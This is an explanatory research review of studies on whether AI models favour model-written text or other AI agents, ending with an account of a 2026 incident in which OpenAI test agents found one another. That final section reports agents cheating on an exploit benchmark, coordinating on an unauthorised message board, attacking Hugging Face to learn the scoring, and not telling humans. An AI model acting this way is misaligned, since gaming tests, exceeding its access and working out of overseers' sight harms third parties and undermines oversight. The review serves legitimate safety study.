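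Researchers could look for a spontaneous signal by running the bargaining game in two versions. In one, the other players might be AIs, and in the other, the agent knows they are all human. A phrase that appeared equally often in both versions would most likely be a leak. If agents used a phrase only when other AIs might be present, and gave better terms to players who used it, that would be evidence of a signal.

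## Whether models favour model-written text when no author is named

In a bargaining game without labels, agents could treat a human worse than they treat each other simply because they prefer the way AI systems write, without working out who wrote each offer. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues looked for this preference in models that choose between options such as products for sale.

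### Products, papers and films

The researchers collected 109 products from an online shop, 100 research papers and 250 films, each with a human-written description. Five models then wrote descriptions of the same items: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. The models received each product's title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description, and each paper's full text without the abstract. For films, they received only the title and year, so their summaries could differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

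The same five models also acted as selectors, each reading the human description and a model's description of the same item and recommending one. The prompt did not mention who wrote either description. Each pair appeared in both orders because some selectors tended to choose the description that came first. Llama did so in 73% of its product choices.

Models might choose model-written text just because it is better. To check this, Laurito and colleagues had 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, make the same choices for texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without knowing who had written what. They define AI–AI bias as the amount by which models' preference for model-written text exceeds people's. The table shows how often each group chose model-written text.

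| Items | Author of the model text | People | Models | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

Six people are a weak basis for comparison, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary. An unusual group of six might explain the gaps for papers and films, but the gap for products is probably too large for that.

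The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which a model rates something more highly because its description is AI-written. They also mention the possibility that models mark down human writing that hints at the writer's class, nationality or ethnicity. Model-written text lacks such hints, so a bias against certain groups of people could look like a bias in favour of AI.

In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the models may have reacted to superficial patterns of style rather than to AI authorship. Yu also suspected that some human texts were less polished, and asked whether the models' preference might reflect efficient communication more than prejudice.

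In their *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answered that experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts. They added that if the models simply preferred effective writing, the research assistants should have preferred the same texts. They largely conceded the point about identity, accepting that the models could be described as reacting to a characteristic AI style. They still consider this a defect, because the style of a description is poor evidence about the product, and the harm to humans is the same. They thus answer the charge that the bias is harmless, but leave open whether the models identified anyone.

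### Separating a model's own text from model text in general

If selectors recognised and favoured their own writing, each should choose its own text more often than other selectors choose that same text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalysing Laurito and colleagues' public counts. The paper is a single-author preprint. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this interest, noting that the answer matters to the business.

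For each kind of item, the results form a table of 25 cells, with a row for each model that wrote and a column for each model that chose. Each cell contains the share of choices in which the selector preferred that writer's text to the human text. Żatuchin fitted a two-way model to these shares:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a*ᵢ is how popular writer *i* is with selectors in general, and *b*ⱼ is how readily selector *j* chooses model-written text in general. The own-model term *γ* applies only when the writer and the selector are the same model, and *e*ᵢⱼ is what remains.

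An invented example with two models shows why the first three terms are needed. Suppose model A chooses its own text over human text 80% of the time and B's text over human text 65% of the time, while B chooses A's text 75% of the time and its own 60%. Both models choose A's text 15 points more often than B's, and A chooses model-written text of either kind 5 points more often than B does. The two own-text cells average 70%, as do the other two, so *γ* is zero, even though A's results alone would look like self-preference.

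In the full tables, *γ* is also the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other 20. For products, these averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, so *γ* was 0.013, an own-model premium of 1.3 percentage points.

| Items | Own-model premium | *p* | Smallest premium the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.013 | 0.24 | 0.045 |
| Papers | −0.010 | 0.74 | 0.046 |
| Films | 0.054 | 0.07 | 0.085 |
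| All three | 0.019 | 0.14 | 0.034 |

Żatuchin calculated *p* by pairing each writer with an "own" selector in all 120 possible ways. For the three tables together, 17 of the 120 pairings gave a premium at least as large as the real one, so a premium of 0.019 could easily be chance. "Usually" in the last column means 80% of the time. The study could therefore have missed a premium of two or three points, but would almost certainly have found a premium of ten points. By comparison, selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

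A model chose its own text more often than any other model chose it in only 4 of 15 cases, and chance would give three. Żatuchin concludes that the models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for those of late 2026, some of which are far better at identifying a text's source.

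### Why counting every choice overstates the result

The data contain 21,828 valid choices. When Żatuchin treated each choice as a separate observation, the own-model effect was 3.9 times its standard error, which would normally count as very strong evidence.

But choices in the same cell are not independent, because they share a writer, a selector and usually a run. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54% of the time in one run, and 66% and 70% of the time in two other runs of the same comparison. With roughly 400 valid choices per run, chance alone would typically move the share by only two or three points. Whatever caused these shifts affected hundreds of choices at once, so collecting more choices in the same run would not average it out. The cell is therefore the better unit of evidence, and there are only 75 cells.

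Across all the tables, the variance between cells was about four times what independent choices would produce. Allowing for this roughly doubles the standard error and cuts the 3.9 to about 2, which is borderline. Counting choices also gives extra weight to films, which supplied more than half of the choices and had the largest premium. The analysis by cell weights all three kinds of item equally.

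Order effects could also have hidden a model's preference for its own text over other models' text. Llama based 72% of its decisions about its own product descriptions on position alone, compared with 26% for other models' descriptions. This made it appear to favour its own text much less than it did. But in the four comparisons with enough data to check, such distortions cancelled out on average.

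### When a model's own text states its own belief

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, published a similar table that appears to show the opposite. They gave a model a question and two conflicting passages, one from Wikipedia and one written by a model, and checked which passage its answer followed. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 each wrote passages and answered questions. Even when only the Wikipedia passage supported the correct answer, the models mostly followed the generated one. On one set of such questions, taken from Google searches, GPT-4 answered 17.7% correctly when it had written the generated passage itself.

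Three of the four models followed their own passages more than any other model's. Żatuchin applied the same two-way model to these results and found an own-model premium of 0.148 (*p* = 0.042, the lowest value possible with four models). The scale here runs from −1 (always following Wikipedia) to 1 (always following the generated passage), so the premium is about seven percentage points.

The test can't separate a model's preference for its own text from its agreement with what the text says. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a novel appeared in 1925. If asked for background, it will probably write a passage with that date. When it later follows this passage over Wikipedia, it may be favouring its own wording or agreeing with the date. In the experiments by Laurito and colleagues, the two product descriptions drew on the same features, so beliefs had less influence.

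Tan and colleagues tested whether models prefer generated passages because the passages agree with the models' existing beliefs. The preference remained strong when the passages contradicted those beliefs, which suggests that belief doesn't explain why models prefer generated passages to Wikipedia. Belief might still explain the smaller difference between a model's own passages and other models'. The two sizes of Llama 2 also followed each other's passages, as did the two GPT models. Bias towards a related model's passages averaged 0.555, close to the 0.595 for a model's own and well above the 0.393 for unrelated models'.

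The evidence on such family effects is mixed. In the data from Laurito and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose each other's text slightly less often than the two-way model predicted, but one pair of related models is weak evidence. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), cited by Żatuchin, found that judges favoured text from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge scored its own output.

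### Familiar wording or a recognised author

Models could share a taste in text if they favour what they find predictable. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed this explanation for self-preference. They took pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on and asked models which answer in each pair was better. For six open-weight models, they also measured the perplexity of both answers, which is lower when a model finds the text more predictable.

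Most of the models favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and several did so more strongly than people did. The researchers compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. For a given difference in perplexity, four of the six judges were about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own. Models tend to have lower perplexity on their own text, so if low perplexity drives the preference, they would favour that text even without recognising it.

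Familiarity could also explain AI–AI bias. Many chat models learn to write in similar ways from similar data, so one model's prose may be more predictable to another than a human's is. Measuring the perplexity of the descriptions that Laurito and colleagues used would test this.

The perplexity explanation is weakest for GPT-4, which showed the strongest self-preference but whose perplexity could not be calculated because the necessary probabilities were unavailable. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues measure the bias as the difference, 0.52.

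Much of that difference could arise without any bias. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 90% of pairs and people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time. In every 100 pairs, they would vote for the other model 18 times, and nine of those votes would be mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with half the votes against GPT-4 and 99% of the votes for it, so its measured bias would be 0.49.

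*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in earlier studies, which is that a judge may give unreliable verdicts on questions it can't answer itself, and some of these favour its own answer by chance. When the researchers compared judges' verdicts on their own answers with those on another model's, only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant. Żatuchin also cites *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality. Eight judges favoured their own text and nine favoured the other.

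The rival explanation is that a model rates its own text higher because it recognises the text as its own. Panickssery and colleagues based this on a link they found between self-recognition and self-preference, which persisted when they fine-tuned models to recognise their own text better. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the best evidence that familiarity is not the full explanation. Pombal and colleagues compared only texts in the quarter that was most predictable to a judge model. If familiarity explained everything, the ratio they used to measure self-preference should have fallen to about 1. It was 1.48 for programming tasks, though only 1.03 for medical conversations.

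On the programming tasks, the ratio rose to 1.88 for texts that the judge correctly identified as its own. This fits the recognition account, but it doesn't show whether recognition or preference came first. Davidson and colleagues found that models tend to claim whichever answer they rate best as their own, so a judge might claim a text because it rated the text highly.

Evidence from labels gives some indirect support to recognition as an explanation for self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only whether a label attributed a text to the judge or to another model, and the judge's scores changed. Familiarity can't explain this, because the text was identical. However, the label supplies an attribution that the judge might never make on its own. Without labels, self-preference was no longer significant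 once the researchers controlled for text quality and each judge's strictness.

Hiding names makes little difference in some settings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Withholding names removed only about 8% of this bias. This doesn't rule out recognition, because a judge could still recognise its own answer by its style. But the judges favoured another answer from their own model family about as much as their own, which suggests that shared style or training matters more than recognising an answer as their own. Style plays some part. According to Żatuchin, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reduced self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in one style.

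Familiarity therefore seems the more likely reason why models generally prefer model-written text, though it doesn't fully explain why some judges favour their own. Those judges may recognise their own text, but the evidence for this is mostly correlational unless an experimenter names the author.

### How a shared taste excludes people

People can lose jobs or sales because models prefer model-written text, even if no model has identified who wrote it. *AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, studied models that screen résumés. Its abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports a bias against human-written résumés of 68% to 88% across major models, even with content quality controlled. The models also preferred résumés they had written themselves to those written by other models. Żatuchin did not find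 this preference for product descriptions, so it may depend on the task.

Laurito and colleagues call the likely result a "gate tax". People would have to pay for a good model to write their applications or advertisements, or lose out to those who do. If AI agents later trade on their own behalf, the same preference for model-written text could lead them to deal mostly with each other.

A strong enough preference for model-written text could have the same effect as recognition in the example of selective helpers. Suppose the helpers are AIs that write like GPT-4, the defectors are humans, and a helper faces one of each and helps the one whose text it prefers. If it chose as the models did between product descriptions, it would help the AI 89% of the time, or eight times as often as the human. In that example, selective helping was worthwhile if this ratio exceeded 2. With the film summaries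 by GPT-3.5, the ratio would be only 1.3. Humans who had a model write for them would also receive the help.

In these experiments, the effect is exclusion, but the models are not coordinating. Agents coordinate when they act together, for instance because each expects the other to return a favour. The model that selects a text chooses alone and gets nothing from the model that wrote it. It would presumably choose the same way if no other AI were choosing. The writer gains nothing either, though in a real shop the sale would benefit the seller, who may be a person.

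A shared taste for model prose also doesn't make the models an in-group, whose members favour each other because they are AIs. Suppose a human in the bargaining game has a model word her offers, while an AI has been told by its user to write like a person. Agents with a taste for model prose will favour the human and pass over the AI, whereas members of an in-group who knew which was the AI would favour it.

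## Experiments that tell a model who its counterpart is

Researchers can tell a model who its counterpart is, so that it doesn't have to work this out itself. This shows whether a belief about the counterpart's identity changes the model's behaviour, but not whether the model could have identified the counterpart unaided. If telling models made no difference, better recognition would be unlikely to produce an AI in-group.

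### A model's own name in a public goods game

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Every round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. Each point contributed returned 0.8 points to both players, so contributing raised the pair's total but lowered the contributor's own score.

The researchers told each model in half the games that its opponent was another AI agent, and in the other half they gave the model's own name, so GPT-4o read that it was playing GPT-4o. In the first two studies the own-name label was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The researchers also told some players to prioritise collective welfare and others to maximise their own payoff, while neutral players received only the rules. They ran 100 games for every combination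 of goals and labels, then repeated the experiment with different wording as Study 2.

The table shows how much a model's average contribution per round, in points out of 10, changed when the label gave the model's own name. It covers the games in which both players had the same goal.

| Model | Collective, Study 1 | Collective, Study 2 | Selfish, Study 1 | Selfish, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
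| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In Study 1, selfish pairs of all four models contributed more under their own names, according to Long and Teplica's figures. This fits their summary of the results, although at one point they write that selfish pairs contributed less. The largest change in any game was 4.2 points, by a selfish Qwen3 whose partner had the collective goal.

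A model that favoured its own copies would presumably be more generous to them regardless of its goal, so favouritism doesn't explain why collective players contributed less. Long and Teplica suggest that these players were wary of being let down. The increase among selfish players fits evidential decision theory, in which a selfish agent cooperates with a copy because it expects the copy to choose as it does. When both players were neutral, the name changed contributions by only 0.1 to 0.5 points.

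Over 20 rounds, players also react to each other, which makes the label's effect harder to isolate. But for every model except Llama 4, a gap of two to three points appeared in the first round, before either player had seen the other move.

In Study 2, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked the models for their reasoning. The average size of the change across all models and combinations of goals fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and some effects reversed. Long and Teplica call the difference "slightly less pronounced", which understates the drop. They changed three things at once, so we can't tell which one mattered, but repetition may have contributed. In one game of Study 1, Sonnet 4 counted the reminders and took them as a growing emphasis on competition. A label can therefore influence a model by suggesting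 what the experimenter considers important, separately from what it tells the model about its counterpart.

In Study 3, four copies of the same model played together, so the label was true. With the collective goal, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more under its own name, whereas in Study 1 it had contributed less. With the selfish goal, Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, but Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Only seven of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. A model's own name can evidently change how much it cooperates, but the direction depends on the model, its goal and the wording. None of the three studies used a human label, so they can't show whether models treat AIs better than people.

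### What models expect of people and of AIs

A label can also change what a model expects its counterpart to do. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) measured such expectations with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is about 22. Players who repeat this reasoning without limit, and expect everyone else to do the same, guess 0.

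Kim told 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that they were playing against humans, other AI models or "AI models like you", and collected 50 guesses per model for each label. Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. The median guess of those 21 models was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. People often choose numbers between 22 and 33, so 20 is a sensible guess against them. These models seem to expect people to reason for a step or two and AIs to continue until they reach 0.

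Kim interprets this difference as self-awareness, but a general belief that AIs are good at such games would be enough to produce it. Adding the words "like you" had little effect, lowering the median guess by an average of 1.15 points among the 21 models. That average excludes models that moved the other way, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, whose median guess was 3 against AIs and 15 against AIs like itself. Across all 28 models, the average difference is about 0.5 points.

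A model that guesses 0 against AIs is still trying to win, not doing them a favour. In the three-player bargaining game, though, similar expectations about other players could look like favouritism. An agent might approach an AI before a human simply to get a quick deal, because it expects the AI to accept an even split at once and the human to hold out for more.

Models' written reasoning also suggests that a label can raise cooperation without making a model care more about its counterpart. Kundu and colleagues gave models similarity scores before a prisoner's dilemma and had another model check the players' reasoning for 17 possible justifications. The player's own payoff was an important consideration in every scenario. As the score rose, the argument that a similar agent will make the same choice became more common, appearing in up to 96% of cases, while concern for the players' joint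 welfare was mostly absent. Some models, including GPT models, tended to treat the other player as an independent decision-maker and usually expected it to defect. The written reasoning fits the way cooperation rose with the score, though such reasoning is not always a reliable guide to what drove a choice.

### Following a wrong majority

An agent that trusts other AIs more than people might side with them in a dispute even if it has no goal of benefiting them. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested how labels affect how often a model adopts others' mistakes. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, on subjects such as line lengths, science and logic. Each question came with the same wrong answer from seven peers. They measured conformity, the share of trials in which a model switched from the answer it gave on its own to its peers'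 answer. Conformity was 13.3% when the researchers did not mention groups.

They then added three kinds of group boundary. In the first, they told the model that it was an AI assistant and that the other participants were either "AI assistants like you" or humans. In the second, the peers were either models from its own family or GPT models. In the third, they assigned the model to Group Blue without explanation and put the peers in Group Blue or Group Green. The table shows conformity for each boundary.

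| Boundary | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The AI label made models significantly more likely to follow a wrong majority. Neither the human label nor the label for a model's own family made a significant difference. The direct gap between the two groups was 12.2 percentage points for the meaningless colours, 9.5 for model families and 5.6 for AIs and humans. The distinction between AIs and humans, which would define an AI in-group, therefore had the weakest effect.

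Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models didn't discount human peers. Developers may have trained the models to defer to people, or the models may have assumed that unlabelled participants in a study were human. If the second explanation is right, the label "human" added no information, which would explain why the result with it (11.8%) was close to the result without labels (13.3%).

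It may also be reasonable for a model to follow AIs more readily than people, since an AI assistant could be expected to know more science than a randomly chosen person. Expected accuracy can't explain the effect of the colours, though, because being in Group Green has no bearing on anyone's accuracy. Labels about reliability also had large effects. Conformity rose to 19.6% when the researchers described the peers as safety-aligned and fell to 6.2% when they described them as not safety-aligned.

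Conformity rose further, to an average of 21.4% across the three boundaries, when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and a single member of the other group gave the correct answer. By contrast, in classic experiments on people, which used no group labels, a single ally sharply reduced conformity. The increase in the model's conformity was smallest for the boundary between AIs and humans, but a person who corrects a group of AI agents still can't assume that being right will be enough to persuade another agent.

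Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Conformity without group labels fell to 6.7%. With labels, it averaged 8.1% when peers were from the model's own group and 5.6% when they were from the other group, and neither differed significantly from 6.7%. Only the colour labels still had significant effects, with conformity at 8.0% for the model's own colour and 4.8% for the other. Agents that reason before they act may therefore be less sensitive to labels than the first results suggest.

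People react to group labels much more strongly than these models did. Soffer and colleagues based their experiment on one by Abrams and colleagues from 1990, in which conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the wrong answers came from a person's own group and fell to 8% when they came from another group.

### Points for one's own group

Wang and colleagues measured favouritism more directly in their experiment with arbitrary groups. Agents chose among 13 numbered ways to split points, where option 7 is the middle and lower numbers favour the agent's own group. The researchers also varied how many points the other group lost through favouritism. In the harshest version, the other group lost 4 points when the agent's own group gained 2, and in the mildest version, it lost 2 when the agent's own group gained 4.

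When both groups consisted of agents, the average choice was 4.7 in the harshest version, 4.2 when gains and losses were equal, and 2.8 in the mildest. The agents were more partial when their group gained more than the other lost. When they believed the other group was human, the averages were between 6.7 and 7.0 in all three versions, about the same as when both recipients belonged to the same group. Over repeated trials, agents increasingly favoured their own group over another group of agents, but their choices moved towards the middle when the other group was human.

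When Wang and colleagues led the agents to doubt that the other group was human, the favouritism returned, and in some versions it was at least as strong as between two groups of agents. The researchers conclude that the agents learned favouritism from human data, and that a separate norm of treating people fairly restrains it as long as an agent believes it is dealing with people.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put agents in groups with arbitrary names and had each agent divide 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of another. Chen measured favouritism as the number of points given to the member of the agent's own group minus the number given to the other. In one version the agent gained nothing however it divided the points, and in the other it could keep points for itself. Favouritism depended a great deal on whether the agent could keep points.

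A bare label produced favouritism of 6.2 points in GPT-4.1 mini when the model could not keep any points for itself, and 1.8 points when it could. Twelve of the 15 OpenAI models showed favouritism of more than 3 points when they could not keep points, and their median fell from about 6 to about 2 when they could. Deleting only the reminder that the agent would receive nothing either way also cut the share of all-or-nothing splits by GPT-4.1 mini from over half to a quarter. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split points almost evenly between the groups in both versions.

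Once giving had a cost, the behaviour the agents had seen from others mattered more than the label. Chen tested this by writing ten-round histories for the agents, controlling exactly how each group appeared to behave. The table shows the resulting favouritism.

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
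| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most models copied what their group had done, even when the group had favoured the other side. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but almost no favouritism towards its own. Astra had seemed free of group bias because it always began with an even split, so every agent in its groups saw only even splits. When it read a history in which others had discriminated, it readily discriminated too.

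An individual's past behaviour could also outweigh its group membership. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and an outsider had been generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. Chen did not label counterparts as AI or human. If the results carried over to those labels, an agent could give more to a generous human than to a stingy AI, but an agent that had watched AIs favour each other might start favouring AIs too.

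### Help for a colleague

Tasks that resemble real work give somewhat more reason to expect favouritism among AIs. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how five models treated other agents in seven settings. In one, an agent had just enough places in a shared computing queue to finish its jobs before a deadline, and a newly arrived agent couldn't run anything unless the first gave some up. In another, an agent reading a shared channel saw a message from a second agent that was struggling with a mathematical proof, and could comfort it, offer help or carry on working.

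The researchers, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, found supportive behaviour of this kind in 38% of cases for Claude Opus 4.8 and 27% to 32% for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3. They call it apparent concern for welfare because a model might also help out of a general habit of helpfulness or an assumption that both agents share a goal.

A label named the other agent's model, sometimes falsely. Claude and Gemini were more supportive of their own families, while Grok was less supportive of other Grok agents. Averaged over all settings, the difference between a model's treatment of its own family and of others was at most 13 percentage points, but it was much larger in some individual tests. In a procurement task, Claude shared resources in 51% of cases with a GPT-5.5 agent labelled Opus 4.8, but in only 15% of cases with an Opus 4.8 agent labelled GPT-5.5.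 The researchers varied the label and the true model independently, and found a clear effect of the label but no significant effect of the true model.

Expected competence doesn't seem to explain this difference, because Claude rated the two models as about equally capable. In 76% of sessions with agents labelled Claude, it justified sharing as efficient. In 87% of sessions with other labels, it said it kept resources because it needed to focus on its own task. Neither explanation refers to the other agent's identity, though identity sometimes appeared in summaries of Claude's reasoning. Asking an agent why it made a choice may therefore fail to reveal favouritism that changing a label would expose.

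The bias varied across settings. Claude favoured its own family in five of the seven, but one of these results did not replicate. Gemini's bias came mainly from the two settings in which Claude showed almost none. As in Chen's games, behaviour also depended on what the model had to give up. When one agent was hostile to another, Claude was less willing to step in if doing so would leave more of its other work undone.

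All the agents that could receive help were AIs, so these results can't show whether models favour AIs over people. Favouring Claude over GPT would also divide AIs into rival groups. Across all five helpers, agents labelled Gemini received the most support and those labelled Grok the least, so a model's reputation may matter as well as its family. Cassel and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues that used trust games, in which a player risks money in the hope that the other will return some of it. Most models sent less money to AI counterparts than to humans, which is the opposite of what an AI in-group would do.

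### An AI in-group, or a habit learned from people

Models might respond to labels because they form an AI in-group. Or, as Wang and colleagues argue, they may have learned from human writing to side with whatever group they belong to, in which case the label "AI" would work the same way as "Group Blue".

In the experiments that allow a comparison, the boundary between AIs and humans mattered less to models than an arbitrary one, the opposite of what we would expect if models formed an AI in-group. The models Soffer and colleagues tested distinguished more strongly between blue and green than between AI and human. The agents Wang and colleagues tested favoured their own group when the other group consisted of agents, but not when it consisted of humans. Both results are easier to explain if models generally favour their own group and developers have also trained them to treat people well.

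Two results are some evidence that models favour other AIs, but neither shows that a model favours AIs in general because they are AIs. Soffer and colleagues found that the AI label raised conformity slightly more than the other own-group labels did, but they measured trust in an answer, which may depend on expected accuracy. Claude gave up resources for agents that it believed to be Claude, but this favouritism was towards its own family.

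Training could also hide an AI in-group. A model might mildly prefer AIs but have a stronger trained disposition to be fair to people, and an experimenter would then see only the fairness. The return of favouritism when agents doubted that the other group was human doesn't support this explanation. Agents with that doubt had reason to think the other group consisted of AIs, and they treated it much as they had treated another group of agents. If they had seen AIs as their in-group, they would have treated people better after mistaking them for AIs, but they treated them worse.

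A learned habit doesn't explain everything either, such as why Grok was less supportive of other Grok agents, or why collective players in Long and Teplica's first study contributed less to an opponent with their own name. Three recent models also ignored arbitrary labels until they had seen others act on them. Part of what looks like loyalty may be imitation, or a prediction of how the counterpart will behave.

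Mixed teams could distinguish a learned group habit from an in-group preference for AIs. Researchers could put both AIs and humans in Group Blue and Group Green, then have an agent divide points that it could otherwise keep. An agent with a learned group habit would favour its own colour, including the humans in it, while an agent that treated AIs as its in-group would favour the AIs in both colours. The researchers would also need to vary what the agent had seen the others do, because most of the models Chen tested adopted whichever pattern of favouritism they had observed. An agent with no initial preference for AIs could therefore start to pass over humans after reading a record of other agents doing so.

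## Incidents in which AI agents found one another

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found each other during a test in which OpenAI intended each of them to work alone. No experimenter had told them who their counterparts were or asked them to find out. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident. The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

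OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's makers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered other agents while looking. From July 8 to 13, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

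### How an agent learned that others existed

Some agents first noticed traces that others had left on an internal system they shared. The agent that founded the main message board reasoned that others might be working on the same or related tasks and posted a request for help. Agents that arrived later could read the board's messages, which discussed the test they were all taking. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote in its reasoning. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were taking part.

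These agents identified each other by context. On a system that OpenAI provides for its agents, an agent that assumes every message comes from another agent will almost always be right, even if it can't tell AI text from human text. Style would have helped little, because many messages were short strings of abbreviations with hardly any of the hedging, adjectives and punctuation habits that identified developers in the tests by Desai and colleagues.

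The founder concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but most had apparently followed its example. It also didn't know that other agents in the same test had started a separate board about five hours earlier. OpenAI had erased an even older board on July 6. Agents therefore came up with the same idea independently several times, much as two copies with the same prompt tend to make the same move.

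### Exact duplicates and the collective

On the board, agents often described themselves by their task and by how much of their run's computing budget was left. Many also took their names from their tasks, so a reader could spot a match from the name alone. They used "exact duplicate" to mean an agent with the same task, not a copy of the same model. Some of these duplicates formed "exact task teams". In the messages and reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote, no agent asks which model another agent is.

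About ten hours after the main board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder. It introduced itself as an exact duplicate with a much larger budget, and chose a variation on the founder's name so that others could tell them apart. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The newcomer later coordinated hundreds of agents. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

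Agents called the whole group a "collective" and sometimes a "swarm". OpenAI's report on the incident mentions both words, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. Critics object that "swarm" makes a technical development sound frightening or human, but the newsletter Understanding AI defends the word on the grounds that the agents were mostly clones working together.

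Neither word shows that the agents formed an AI in-group, since people who pool their efforts also call themselves a collective. The board also had few if any humans for the agents to exclude. Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages and linked 99 of them to agents.

### Doubts about who was writing

Anyone on the board could post under any name. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had confused two names and accidentally posted as another agent, which triggered an unwanted action. A different agent worried in its reasoning that a message might come from an agent posing as someone else.

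Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Each published a key, which let readers check that later messages came from whoever had published it. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Such a signature shows that two messages have the same author, but not whether that author is an AI. A human who published a key would have passed the same check. The doubts that Wijk and colleagues quote were about which agent was writing. None were about whether the writer was human, which members of an AI in-group would have had reason to ask unless they assumed that only agents could reach the board.

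One unusual case involved self-recognition. An agent that had lost its recent memory in a technical reset found messages on the board that it did not remember sending, and reasoned that it had written them. It could have worked this out from its name on the messages alone.

### Whether to tell a human

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to what other agents were doing. They found between three and six such agents, none of which did so. One considered reporting exposed credentials but decided this was not its task. Another noted that there was no user to notify. Some agents raised concerns on the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

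The agents' reasoning gives little evidence that they stayed silent because they had formed an in-group against people, although we would expect such a group to stay silent. Agents often wrote about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding anything from humans. Most seem not to have thought of telling a person.

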